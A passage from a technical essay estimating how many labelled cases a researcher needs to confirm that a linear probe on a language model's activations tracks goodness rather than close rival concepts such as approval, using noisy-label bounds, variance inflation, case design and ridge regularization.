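These are conservative estimates. For a single rival, adding up the exact probabilities gives 3 cases instead of 6 at η = 0.1, 7 instead of 14 at η = 0.2, and about 67 instead of 147 at η = 0.4.

Going from 1 rival to 100 multiplies the count by about 2.5, but going from 10% wrong labels to 40% multiplies it by about 25. As η approaches one half, the formula comes close to

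m ≈ 2·ln(k/δ) / (1 − 2η)²

so halving the distance to one half makes the count four times as large. For one rival, the researcher needs 597 conflict cases at η = 0.45 and about 15,000 at η = 0.49. Nowak arrives at this version directly, with a different inequality, for labels on cases where two candidates disagree.

A researcher who is short of conflict cases can lower η by asking several judges about each one. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong 16% of the time. With ten rivals, the number of cases then falls from 61 to 18, but the number of judgments rises from 61 to 90. Nowak also finds that repeating every question uses more labels than necessary. A better method keeps all the candidates and gives each one a weight. After each label, it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the label and lowers the others, much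 like the Bayesian calculation for the hiding place. It then picks the case that divides the total weight most evenly between candidates that predict "good" and candidates that predict "bad". The proof requires the method to assume a somewhat higher error rate than the true one, so that no single label moves the weights too far.

The researcher doesn't need to know η exactly, since an upper limit is enough for planning. The labels themselves also give an estimate. Angluin and Laird show that a candidate that differs from the right concept on a share d of the cases should contradict the labels at a rate of

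η + d(1 − 2η)

This is lowest when d is 0. So if the right concept is on the list, the lowest mismatch rate among the candidates is roughly η.

### Sharing cases between rivals

The table gives m, the number of conflict cases needed for each rival. The total depends on how many rivals each case can separate from goodness. If each case separates goodness from only one rival, ten rivals at η = 0.1 require 10 × 11 = 110 cases, and a hundred rivals require 1,500. If every case separates goodness from all the rivals, the total is m, which is 11 for ten rivals and 15 for a hundred.

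In that second situation, even m is more than necessary. There are only two labels, so if goodness differs from every rival on a case, all the rivals predict the same label for it. They therefore have the same number of mismatches, and goodness beats either all of them or none. The 6 cases needed for one rival at η = 0.1 are thus enough for any number of rivals. If goodness loses, though, these cases can't show which rival is right.

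The L8 array falls between these extremes. With six rivals and η = 0.1, the formula gives m = 10. Each full round of eight case types contains four conflict cases for every rival, so three rounds, or 24 cases, are enough. At η = 0.2, m is 22 and the researcher needs six rounds, or 48 cases. If the researcher can't design the cases, the total is roughly m divided by the disagreement rate q, which depends on how close the directions are.

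The total number of cases needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of rivals if all the rivals can use the same cases, and roughly in proportion if each needs its own. A researcher with a long list of rivals should look for cases like the leak, where many rivals fail at once, before collecting more ordinary ones.

### Errors that follow a rival

All of these counts assume that mistakes are equally likely on every case. But a judge who confuses wrong with unpopular labels the wallet, the robbery and the promise correctly, because approval and goodness agree on them, and mislabels the hiding place, where they differ.

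A researcher might have 400 anchor cases, 20 of which are conflict cases between goodness and approval. If the judges label 12 of those 20 by approval and make no other mistakes, only 3% of all the labels are wrong. At that rate, 3 conflict cases would be plenty if errors were random. But here the labels match approval in 12 of the conflict cases and goodness in only 8, so approval fits the labels better than goodness does.

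If 60% of the labels on conflict cases follow approval, the same bound applies with goodness and approval swapped, so with 147 conflict cases goodness has less than a 5% chance of tying or winning. More cases of the same kind would lower that chance further.

Judges may also make random slips. Suppose that each label on a conflict case follows approval with probability a and goodness otherwise, and that a slip then reverses it with probability e. The probability that the label is wrong is

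e + a(1 − 2e)

With one slip in ten labels and approval as the only rival, the count for δ = 0.05 rises like this:

| Share of labels that follow approval (a) | Wrong labels on conflict cases | Conflict cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 12 |
| 20% | 26% | 23 |
| 30% | 34% | 56 |
| 40% | 42% | 232 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | more cases favour approval |

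The turning point is a = 50% no matter how common slips are. Asking more judges about each case helps if a minority of judges follow approval on every case, because the majority outvotes them. It does not help with a case on which most judges follow approval.

Errors like these can make a single error rate for the whole set misleading. The error rate that matters for each rival is the one on its own conflict cases. Judges who follow approval still label the promise correctly, so it remains as good a test of harmlessness as before. But they wrongly label the hiding place "bad", as approval and legality both predict, so it becomes a worse test of those two rivals.

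Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, calculate how few bad examples it takes to make two concepts impossible to tell apart. In their model, an opponent who knows the right concept can replace a fixed share of the examples with anything. Suppose that goodness and approval disagree on 10% of cases. If the opponent controls one example in eleven, or about 9%, it can make fake conflict examples as common as genuine ones. The data then look the same whether goodness or approval is right, so no method can separate them with any number of examples. For a disagreement rate of q, the critical share is q/(1 + q), so the less often a rival disagrees with goodness, the fewer bad examples it takes. If judges make mistakes only on conflict cases, the two concepts tie once half of the conflict labels are wrong, which here is only 5% of all labels.

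A researcher can sometimes notice such errors by comparing the winner's mismatches on different kinds of case. Among the 400 cases above, approval contradicts 8 of the 20 labels on conflict cases and none of the 380 others. If random errors had caused the 8 mismatches, there should be about 150 among the others, so chance alone doesn't explain them. But if the judges had followed approval on all 20 conflict cases, approval would fit every label, and the labels alone would not reveal the errors. The researcher would then need some other reason to trust the labels, although people are most likely to disagree about conflict cases.

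### Rivals nobody listed

Eliminating every rival on the list doesn't confirm goodness if the correct concept was left off. The running example did not include compassion as a rival. Compassion arguably predicts the same label as goodness for the wallet, the robbery, the hiding place, the promise and the leak, so a researcher could eliminate approval, legality and harmlessness without noticing that compassion fits just as well. A conflict case is easy to write once someone thinks of compassion. For example, an examiner fails a likeable, hard-working student whose paper isn't good enough.

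Learning theorists have a version of the teaching dimension for a target outside the listed family. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains that the aim is then only to leave at most one listed concept that fits the labels. That concept may still be the wrong one.

Because m grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, lengthening the list increases m only slowly. With η = 0.1, m is 15 for a hundred rivals and 33 for a million. A researcher could therefore include every variation and combination of concepts that a computer can generate, provided that goodness differs from each of them on at least 33 of the cases.

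Random sampling can rule out concepts that nobody has examined individually, as long as they belong to a finite collection that also contains the right one. For labels without errors, Angluin and Laird give the number of cases needed as (1/ε)·ln(N/δ), where N is the size of the collection, ε is the largest disagreement rate the researcher will accept, and δ is the accepted chance that a concept exceeding that rate still fits every case. With a million concepts and both ε and δ at 5%, this comes to 337 cases. The researcher can then be 95% confident that every concept that fits all 337 disagrees with the right one on at most 5% of cases from the same source. If that source consists of everyday situations, a concept that differs from goodness only in rare or extreme ones will easily stay under 5%.

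Designed cases can also fail to separate goodness from some concepts. In the L8 array, the goodness column is positive exactly when approval and legality have the same sign. A concept such as "the law and public opinion agree" therefore gets the same labels as goodness in all eight types, and repeating the array would never separate the two. Lin and Stufken call such effects aliased. For the four concepts of the running example, they give an array of strength 3 that also has eight rows. With that array, any rule that combines just two of the rivals disagrees with goodness on half of the types, but a rule that combines all three can still match it on every type.

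Another option is to let a program propose the rivals. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method for labels that fit more than one rule. It uses unlabelled examples to learn several different rules that fit the labels, then uses a few extra labels to pick one. Applied to anchor cases, this method might find a direction that no one had thought to name. But the few rules it learns may not include goodness or its most dangerous rival.

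If none of the listed candidates is right, cases chosen to split them may be poor guides, so Nowak suggests a precaution. The researcher uses a third of the labels to pick one candidate by the usual search, and another third to pick the candidate with the fewest mismatches on randomly drawn cases. The last third go to cases on which these two candidates disagree, to decide between them. With n labels in total, the final choice's error rate is on average at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two, or 10 percentage points with 300 labels. This protects against choosing a needlessly poor candidate from the list, but it doesn't help find a candidate that the list lacks.

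## How does closeness between concepts raise the number?

The counts above include only conflict cases. If a researcher draws situations at random, only a share q of them will separate goodness from a given rival, and q gets smaller as the two directions get closer.

### From cosine to number of cases

If activations vary equally in all directions and each concept's boundary between good and bad runs through their average, the score correlation equals the cosine, and the earlier rule for the disagreement rate becomes

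q = arccos(cosine)/π

A University of Toronto tutorial on an algorithm for splitting networks in two explains this rule geometrically. Only the part of an activation that lies in the plane of the two directions affects the two scores, and that part is equally likely to point any way within the plane. The two boundaries are lines in this plane that cross at the origin, at the same angle θ as the directions. The two concepts give different labels to activations that fall in the two opposite wedges of angle θ between the lines, which together take up 2θ of the full 2π. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes a search method that uses the same rule to find similar vectors by recording which side of many random boundaries each vector falls on.

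The exact rule needs this symmetry, but a similar rule holds more widely. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) covers a broad family of distributions that includes bell curves and uniform distributions over any convex shape. For any distribution in this family with the same variance in every direction, the disagreement rate is at least a fixed multiple of the angle.

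To turn q into a number of cases, recall that each conflict case multiplies the bound on a rival's chance of tying or winning by 2√(η(1 − η)). Every other case multiplies it by 1. A random case therefore multiplies it on average by 1 − q(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))), and the number of random cases that is enough for k rivals is

n = ln(k/δ) / −ln(1 − q(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

With ten rivals, one wrong label in ten and δ = 0.05, this gives 38 cases if every rival has a cosine of 0.5 with goodness, 90 at 0.9, 129 at 0.95 and 292 at 0.99. The 292 cases contain about 13 conflict cases per rival on average, slightly more than the 11 that were enough when the researcher was guaranteed to get them, because n has to allow for samples that happen to contain fewer.

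For small angles, q is close to √(2(1 − cosine))/π, so n is roughly proportional to 1/√(1 − cosine). Raising the cosine from 0.9 to 0.99 makes 1 − cosine ten times smaller and n about three times larger. When the cosine reaches 1, q is 0, so the denominator is 0 and no finite number of cases is enough.

If the activations have a bell-shaped distribution but vary more in some directions than in others, the score correlation replaces the cosine throughout.

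### Conflicts between close concepts are hard to label

The formula gives too low a number for close concepts because it assumes that judges make mistakes equally often on every case. When the angle between two concepts is small, the conflict cases lie in thin wedges along the boundary. Balcan and Long prove that, for their whole family of distributions, nearly all the conflict cases fall in a band around the boundary whose width is proportional to the angle. Most of these cases are only slightly good or slightly bad, and judges probably make most of their mistakes on such cases.

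Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study labels with this kind of error. In their model, the probability of the label "good" is

1 / (1 + e^(−τs))

where s is the case's goodness score in standard deviations and τ is how sharply the judges distinguish good from bad. With τ = 5.3, judges mislabel 10% of random cases overall, as before. But they are guessing when s is 0, and they are wrong only 0.5% of the time when s is 1.

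Hsu and Mazumdar prove that under this model, the average evidence a label gives for the right direction over a rival is exactly proportional to 1 − ρ. Roughly, this is because the evidence from a label grows with the square of the gap between the two concepts' scores, and the average squared gap is 2(1 − ρ). For activations that vary equally in all directions, n therefore grows like 1/(1 − cosine), much faster than before.

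The same kind of error bound gives approximate counts for this model, again with ten rivals and δ = 0.05:

| Cosine | Average distance of a conflict case from the goodness boundary | Cases needed if errors are equally common everywhere | Cases needed if errors cluster at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 38 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 90 | 120 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 129 | 225 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 292 | 1,070 |

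The distances are in standard deviations of the goodness score and average 0.80 across all cases. At a cosine of 0.5, clustered errors help, because most conflict cases are far enough from the boundary for judges to label them correctly. At a cosine of 0.99, judges mislabel about 39% of the conflict cases but only 10% of all cases.

The last column also assumes that the researcher knows how errors depend on the score and weights each label accordingly. Simply counting mismatches, as in the previous section, treats a label on a borderline case as being as reliable as any other. At a cosine of 0.99, counting this way raises the number needed from about 1,070 to about 4,800.

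All of this depends on judges hesitating where the model's goodness score is close to zero. That seems likely for a random sample of everyday situations. But a researcher may find a case that judges label confidently even though its score is close to zero, so the clustering of errors is mainly a problem for randomly sampled cases.

A probe that can choose any direction needs far more cases. For its direction to end up closer to goodness than to a rival concept, its error must be less than about half the distance between the two concepts' directions. At a cosine of 0.99, half that distance is 0.07. Hsu and Mazumdar show that reaching an error of ε in d dimensions takes on the order of d/ε cases if the labels are nearly clean, and d/(τε²) if they are moderately noisy. For 2,048 dimensions and τ = 5.3, the second expression gives about 77,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

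### Weighing concepts that overlap

A researcher who suspects that the ratings mix goodness with other concepts has to estimate the weight of each concept. The weight on goodness is how much the rating changes when goodness changes and the other concepts stay the same. The researcher can estimate it only from the part of the goodness score that the scores for the other concepts can't predict.

To isolate that part, one can predict the goodness scores from the rivals' scores and subtract the prediction. What remains has a share 1 − R² of the original variance, and regressing the ratings on it gives the same goodness weight as the full regression. This is where the 1 − R² in O'Brien's formula comes from. Compared with no overlap, the variance is larger by a factor of

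VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

This is the variance inflation factor. It also quantifies Goldberger's point about small samples, because n overlapping cases provide as much information about the goodness weight as n(1 − R²) cases without overlap. If R² is 0.98, 400 overlapping cases provide only as much information as 8 cases without overlap.

A simple example is a set of k rivals that all have the same correlation ρ with goodness and with each other. By symmetry, the best prediction of goodness uses the rivals' average. If each score has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k and a covariance of ρ with goodness. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives

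R² = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, derive by inverting the correlation matrix. The variance inflation factor is then

VIF = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + kρ))

For one rival this equals 1/(1 − ρ²), and as k grows it approaches 1/(1 − ρ). The limit is (1 + ρ) times the one-rival value, so adding any number of further rivals of this kind less than doubles the variance. Rivals that correlate equally with each other and with goodness share a component. The first rival already captures much of it, so the others add mostly redundant information.

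*A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) turns this into a rule for planning studies. The researcher calculates the sample size for one predictor alone and multiplies it by the VIF. One example is a study of post-traumatic stress in Vietnam veterans, which used the change in heart rate during combat videos as a predictor. The study needed 905 patients for that predictor alone. Three other bodily measurements accounted for 10% of the variance in heart-rate change, which raised the number to 1,005.

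Suppose a researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that the goodness weight isn't zero, at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose also that a change of one standard deviation in goodness moves the rating by as much as one standard deviation of the noise. The number of cases is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × VIF ≈ 7.85 × VIF

With no overlap, this is about 8. With overlap, it rises as follows:

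| Correlation ρ | 1 rival | 5 rivals | 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 | 66 | 78 |
| 0.95 | 81 | 132 | 156 |
| 0.99 | 395 | 655 | 778 |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the number of cases needed far more than going from one rival to a hundred. The formula ignores the few extra cases that a regression needs for each additional coefficient, so the smallest numbers are too low. A regression with a hundred rivals can't run on 78 cases. The effect assumed here is also large. If goodness moved the ratings half as much, all the numbers would be four times as high.

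With yes-or-no labels, the variance increases by approximately the same factor. Hsieh and colleagues take this result from earlier work on predictors with a bell-shaped distribution, and their own simulations support it for predictors with only two values.

### Sixteen rivals that look harmless

The doubling limit holds only when the rivals are as close to each other as they are to goodness. If they point in different directions, each can account for a different part of goodness.

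Take sixteen directions v₁ to v₁₆, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to each other, and suppose that the goodness direction is

w = ¼(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₆)

Suppose the goodness direction is the sum of sixteen perpendicular rival directions of length 1, each multiplied by ¼. It has length 1, because 16 × (¼)² = 1, and its cosine with each rival is 0.25. If activations vary equally in all directions, each rival on its own would increase the variance of the goodness weight by only 7%, so a researcher who checked the rivals one by one would see nothing to worry about.

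Together, though, the sixteen rivals reproduce goodness exactly, because the goodness score equals a quarter of the sum of their scores for every activation. R² is therefore 1 and the VIF is infinite. The equation holds for any text, so no conflict case can break this tie, unlike the tie in a diagonal set, which comes from a poor choice of cases.

In general, if k rivals are perpendicular to each other and each has a cosine of c to goodness, then R² = kc². Eight of the sixteen rivals would give a VIF of 2. Fifteen would give a VIF of 16, and the researcher would need 126 cases by the power calculation above. With all sixteen, R² would be 1, so no number of cases would be enough.

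Choosing a single concept is still easy at a cosine of 0.25, because goodness and each other concept give different labels on about 42% of random cases. With one label in ten wrong, 32 cases are enough to pick goodness out of the seventeen candidates. But these cases don't distinguish labels that follow goodness from labels that follow all sixteen other concepts equally.

If goodness in the model is simply the sum of sixteen concepts that are all parts of morality, such as honesty, kindness and fairness, then a researcher who finds the sum seems to have found goodness, and there is nothing to tell apart. But if some of the sixteen are concepts like approval or pleasant wording, the model has the wrong concept of goodness, and no labels can show how much weight those concepts have beyond their share in the goodness direction.

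So the largest cosine on a list of rivals is a poor guide to how hard the weights are to estimate, and R² has to be calculated from all the rivals at once. Because R² rises as rivals are added, it also limits how long the list can usefully be. Adding thousands of rivals does little harm when choosing a single concept, but it can ruin a regression. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions account on average for a share k/d of any other direction. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, 1,024 random rivals would therefore roughly double the variance of the goodness weight, and 2,048 rivals that don't duplicate each other would make the weight impossible to estimate.

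### What simulations show about fixed cut-offs

Many researchers remove a predictor or merge it with another if its VIF exceeds a fixed cut-off, usually 4 or 10. O'Brien objected to this practice in 2007, and van der Lubbe and colleagues have since tested it on simulated data. They used sample sizes from 100 to 100,000 and VIFs from 1 to 50, with 1,000 datasets for each combination. Most of their simulations fitted a regression with six predictors and examined the weight of one. A change of one standard deviation in that predictor moved the outcome by 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise, which is close to the assumption behind the table above.

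Overlap made the estimates much less precise in small samples. The true weight was 2, and at a VIF of 50 the average error was 0.99 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. The variance formula predicts these errors almost exactly. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true weight about 95% of the time, even at a VIF of 50.

They also measured how often the entire confidence interval lay within 0.189 of the true weight, a margin chosen so that 1,000 cases without overlap would succeed 80% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the success rate fell to zero by a VIF of 3, which is below both of the usual cut-offs. With 5,000 cases it reached zero at a VIF of 15, and with 10,000 at 30. With 50,000 or more it stayed high up to a VIF of 50, where a researcher following either cut-off would remove a variable.

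Detecting that the weight isn't zero is easier. Even with 100 cases, the power for the largest effect stayed above 80% until the VIF reached about 14. Van der Lubbe and colleagues conclude that researchers should always interpret a VIF together with the sample size rather than mechanically apply a fixed threshold.

When the VIF stayed the same, the results were nearly identical whether one or five other predictors overlapped with the main one, and whether there were six predictors in total or twenty. This fits the formula, in which the number of other predictors matters only through R².

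Removing a rival to lower the VIF can be much worse than leaving it in. When the simulated regressions left out a predictor that affected the outcome, the other predictors absorbed its effect. The estimate of the main weight was too high by about 0.5 at a VIF of 2 and by 0.57 at higher values. Larger samples did not reduce this error. Even at a VIF of 1.1, the confidence interval never fell within the margin at any sample size.

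If raters judged partly by approval and a researcher dropped approval from the regression because it overlapped with goodness, the standard error of the goodness weight would shrink. But the estimate would include some of approval's influence, so the ratings would appear to follow goodness more closely than they do.

### What choosing the cases can and can't fix

The score correlation depends on which cases are used, so a researcher can lower it by choosing different ones. Crossing the concepts, as the L8 array does, removes it. If the model's scores follow the design, R² is 0 and the VIF is 1.

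But crossing doesn't change the cosine, which limits how far apart the scores can be. For an activation x of length R, measured from the average, the gap between two concepts' scores is (w − v)·x. This can't be larger than the length of w − v times the length of x, so

gap ≤ R√(2(1 − cosine))

The limit on the gap between the two scores is R at a cosine of 0.5, 0.45R at 0.9 and 0.14R at 0.99. In the running example, the hiding place scores +2 for goodness and −1 for approval, a gap of 3. With an activation of length 10, this gap is possible only if the cosine is at most 0.955. At that cosine, the activation would have to lie entirely along the difference between the two directions, so it could not also represent the family, the government or the neighbours.

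Crossing the cases removes the correlation but also limits how much the scores can vary. This improves the (1 − R²) term in the variance formula but worsens the Σx² term.

Closeness raises the number of cases needed by the same factor whether the researcher uses the best possible cases or random cases whose activations vary equally in all directions. If goodness had no rivals, the best cases would have activations of length R that point straight along the goodness direction or straight against it, with scores of +R and −R. With one rival, the most informative cases for the goodness weight are neutral on the rival and as extreme as possible on goodness. Their scores are only ±R√(1 − cosine²), so the sum of squares is smaller by a factor of 1 − cosine², and the researcher needs 1/(1 − cosine²) times as many cases. At a cosine of 0.99, that is about 50 times as many.

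Choosing cases deliberately can still lower the number needed at every cosine, although close concepts will need many more than distant ones. Random activations of length R in d dimensions have a score variance of only R²/d along any one direction, because most of their length lies in other directions. Activations along a chosen direction have a variance of up to R², so each case can provide up to d times as much information as a random one. Real situations will never come close to that gain, but even a small part of it would matter in a space with thousands of dimensions.

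Choosing cases helps in another way if a researcher wants to find a direction freely. Balcan and Long analyse a method that repeatedly collects labels for cases close to the current estimate of the boundary, where the remaining candidates would give different labels. If the labels are correct, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/ε when cases are random, and to about ln(1/ε) with this method. For an error rate of 1%, these values are 100 and 4.6, before multiplying by the number of dimensions and a constant. The gain will be smaller if judges are close to guessing on the cases near the boundary.

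### Aiming the cases at the differences

*Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) studies how to choose measurements to find the best of several options. Each measurement gives a noisy reward that depends linearly on an option's features, so testing one option also provides information about the others. It can therefore make sense to test an option that has already been ruled out, if the result helps to separate two that could still be the best.

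The idea carries over to anchor cases if the options are candidate directions and the measurements are ratings of cases. Let θ be the direction behind the ratings, and let A be the sum of xxᵀ over the cases rated so far. The uncertainty about which of two candidates, w and v, agrees better with θ is then proportional to

(w − v)ᵀA⁻¹(w − v)

Soare and colleagues' method, XY-allocation, repeatedly adds the case that makes the largest of these uncertainties as small as possible. The standard alternative, G-optimal design, reduces wᵀA⁻¹w and vᵀA⁻¹v to estimate each candidate's own agreement with θ as precisely as possible.

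A small example shows the difference. Suppose activations have two entries, goodness points along (2, 1) and approval along (1, 2), so their cosine is 0.8. The researcher has two types of case to choose from, with activations of the same length:

| Activation | Goodness score | Approval score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 1.3 | −1.3 | 2.7 |

One type of case is an extremely good and popular act, and the other is a moderately good act that is moderately unpopular. G-optimal design would take three quarters of its cases from the first type, because both candidates, goodness and approval, lie mostly in that direction. Those cases don't help tell the two apart. XY-allocation takes nearly all of its cases from the second type, so it needs only about a quarter as many to separate goodness from approval equally well.

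Soare and colleagues show that the number of measurements is proportional to this uncertainty, for the best mix of cases, divided by the square of the gap in reward between the best option and its competitor. If goodness is behind the ratings, it agrees perfectly with θ and the rival agrees to the extent of the cosine, so the gap is 1 − cosine. With activations of length R along w − v, the uncertainty is proportional to 2(1 − cosine)/R², and dividing by (1 − cosine)² gives

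n ∝ 2 / (R²(1 − cosine))

The number grows at the same rate as it does for random cases whose errors cluster at the boundary. If the researcher spread the cases evenly over all d dimensions, the number would be d times larger. With several rivals, the cases have to cover only the k differences between goodness and those rivals, and k is usually far smaller than d.

Later work supports this approach. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find every option within a fixed margin of the best one. It proves that a method using the same design comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible number of measurements.

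*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't always necessary to compare every pair of options. Even in a harder problem, where the rewards change over time, it is enough to compare neighbours. Two options are neighbours if the line between them is an edge of the shape formed by all the options. An option that beats all its neighbours also beats everything else. This saves many comparisons when there are many options evenly spaced around a circle. But a handful of concept directions in a space of thousands of dimensions will normally all be neighbours of each other, so comparing only neighbours doesn't help a researcher with a short list of rival concepts.

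The fixed version of XY-allocation uses only the activations and the candidate directions, not the ratings. A researcher can therefore run thousands of written situations through the model, compute the gaps between the candidates' scores, and pick the cases before collecting any ratings. The gaps would also show when a situation written as a conflict case is not one for the model, as with some of Cho and colleagues' sentences. If even the widest gap in the pool is small compared with the noise in the ratings, the researcher will need either very many ratings or better situations.

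## What does regularization do to the count?

Researchers rarely fit a probe to labels alone. They usually add a penalty on large weights, so that the probe doesn't follow every random error in the labels. Ridge regression, the most common version, finds the weights that minimize

Σ(rating − prediction)² + λ·Σβ²

The lasso penalty is λ·Σ|β|. A penalty makes the software return a single set of weights even when several candidates fit the cases equally well, and the output doesn't show the tie.

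### One answer where the cases allow many

On a diagonal set, the predictions depend on the concept weights only through their combined effect, S. The penalty alone therefore determines how S is divided. If concept j varies with strength aⱼ, the division with the smallest sum of squares is

βⱼ = S·aⱼ / Σa²

With the four agreed cases in the earlier table, every aⱼ is 1 and ridge gives each concept a quarter of S. If the legality scores were twice as large as the others, ridge would give legality 2/7 of S and the other three concepts 1/7 each. The lasso would put all the weight on legality, because a unit of weight there changes the predictions most.

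*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) traces the name "ridge" to the long, flat trough of nearly equal fits that appears when variables overlap. On a diagonal set, the trough is perfectly flat, and the penalty selects one point on it.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that ridge always gives identical variables equal weights, and that the lasso has no unique solution for them, because every split of the total weight without negative weights fits equally well and has the same penalty. In an example from *Linear Models*, the manual of the software library scikit-learn, a lasso algorithm gives two identical columns weights of 0.6 and 0, though 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3, would do equally well. Even without a penalty, scikit-learn assigns equal weights of 0.5 to another pair of identical columns, because it returns the smallest weights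 that give the best fit.

None of these answers is evidence about goodness. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that ridge results change when someone rescales the variables, so researchers usually standardize them first. On a diagonal set, standardizing gives every concept the same weight, but that equality also comes from the method. The package glmnet also lets users penalize some variables more than others. A researcher who penalized the three rivals ten times as heavily as goodness would find 77% of the weight on goodness, regardless of which concept the raters had in mind.

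Zou and Hastie show algebraically that ridge gives the same answer as ordinary regression with one invented case added per concept, and these cases supply the extra information. Each invented case scores √λ on its own concept and 0 on all the others, and has a rating of 0. With λ = 10, the invented case for goodness is an act that scores about 3.2 on goodness and that raters call neutral. On a diagonal set, only the invented cases separate the concepts. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) calls ridge a popular "if questionable" response to overlap, and describes overlap as essentially a problem with the data.

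### Shrinkage falls mostly on the difference

When two concepts overlap imperfectly, the cases do contain information about the difference between them, but ridge removes much of it. Suppose the goodness scores x₁ and the approval scores x₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Replace them with a shared part and a difference:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Over n cases, Σu² = n(1 + ρ), Σv² = n(1 − ρ) and Σuv = 0. The sum of squared weights is the same in the new variables as in the old ones, so the problem splits into two separate regressions. The ridge weight on u is Σuy/(Σu² + λ), where y is the rating, and without a penalty it would be Σuy/Σu². Ridge therefore keeps these fractions of the unpenalized weights:

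- shared part: n(1 + ρ) / (n(1 + ρ) + λ)
- difference: n(1 − ρ) / (n(1 − ρ) + λ)

To keep 90%, n(1 + ρ) or n(1 − ρ) has to reach 9λ. With λ = 10, this takes the following numbers of cases:

| Correlation ρ | Cases to recover 90% of the shared part | Cases to recover 90% of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 47 | 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 9,000 |

Suppose the ratings depend only on goodness, with a weight of 1, and ρ is 0.95. With 47 cases, ridge gives average weights of 0.55 to goodness and 0.36 to approval. With 400 cases the weights are 0.83 and 0.16, and with 1,800 they are 0.95 and 0.05.

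Ordinary accuracy tests would hardly reveal the problem, because even with 47 cases the predictions correlate at 0.99 with the true goodness scores. But for a case that scores +2 on goodness and −1 on approval, like the hiding place, the predicted rating is 0.74 instead of 2.

Adding rivals doesn't make ridge shrink the differences between concepts any further if every pair of concepts, including goodness, has the same correlation. The shared part then keeps a fraction n(1 + kρ)/(n(1 + kρ) + λ), and each difference keeps the same fraction as before. In general, as *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) explains, ridge shrinks each independent pattern in the data according to how much the data vary along it.

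The ridge penalty λ doesn't affect the chance of correctly identifying which of two standardized concepts has the larger weight, because it shrinks the estimated difference and its standard error by the same fraction. If a change of one standard deviation in goodness moves the rating by one standard deviation of the noise, a fit to 109 cases gives goodness the larger weight 95% of the time at ρ = 0.95. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to choose between goodness and approval, but using the fitted direction as a goal requires many more cases or a smaller penalty.

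### A penalty that grows with the sample

Collecting more cases restores the difference only if λ grows more slowly than n. Whether a fixed penalty setting meets this condition depends on the software. For ridge, scikit-learn adds the penalty to the total squared error, so a fixed setting matters less as cases accumulate. The glmnet package averages the error over the cases before adding the penalty, so a fixed setting corresponds to a λ that grows in proportion to n.

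If λ = cn, then n cancels, and the difference keeps the fraction

(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + c)

With ρ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, ridge recovers 95% of the shared part and 33% of the difference, whether there are 400 cases or 4 million. If the ratings depend only on goodness, ridge gives goodness a weight of 0.64 and approval a weight of 0.31. More cases make these weights more precise but don't bring them closer to the correct values of 1 and 0.

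### Fitting conflict cases through their incidental features

A probe that can use all 2,048 entries of an activation can also go wrong because, with only 400 cases, many different directions usually fit every label perfectly. As λ approaches zero, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction, which has the smallest weights for which every case scores at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary.

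A probe with small weights can still track the wrong concept. Every case has incidental features that hardly any other case shares, such as the cellar in one story or the name of a town in another. A probe can correct its score for one case by putting a little weight on that case's incidental features, which leaves the other scores almost unchanged.

Suppose there are 390 agreed cases and 10 conflict cases between goodness and approval, and all the labels follow goodness. The model represents approval more strongly, so the scores are ±1 for goodness and ±3 for approval. Each activation also has an incidental part of length 10, perpendicular to those of the other cases. A weight of 1 on goodness alone would fit all 400 labels, but the maximum-margin probe fits them equally well with a sum of squared weights of 0.33, compared with 1. In this probe, goodness contributes 0.33 to the score of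 a good act and approval contributes 0.62 to the score of a popular one.

The good but unpopular acts in the training set therefore score 0.33 − 0.62 = −0.29 before their incidental features are counted, and those features add the 1.29 needed to reach 1. A new act of this kind has different incidental features, so its score stays near −0.29. If those features point in random directions in the remaining 2,046 dimensions, the probe gets nearly all new conflict cases wrong despite getting all ten training ones right.

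This happens partly because the model represents approval more strongly than goodness, and partly because there are few conflict cases. If the model represented approval no more strongly than goodness, the new act would score +0.17. If 50 of the 400 cases were conflict cases, it would score +0.38, even with approval represented more strongly.

### The 2020 results

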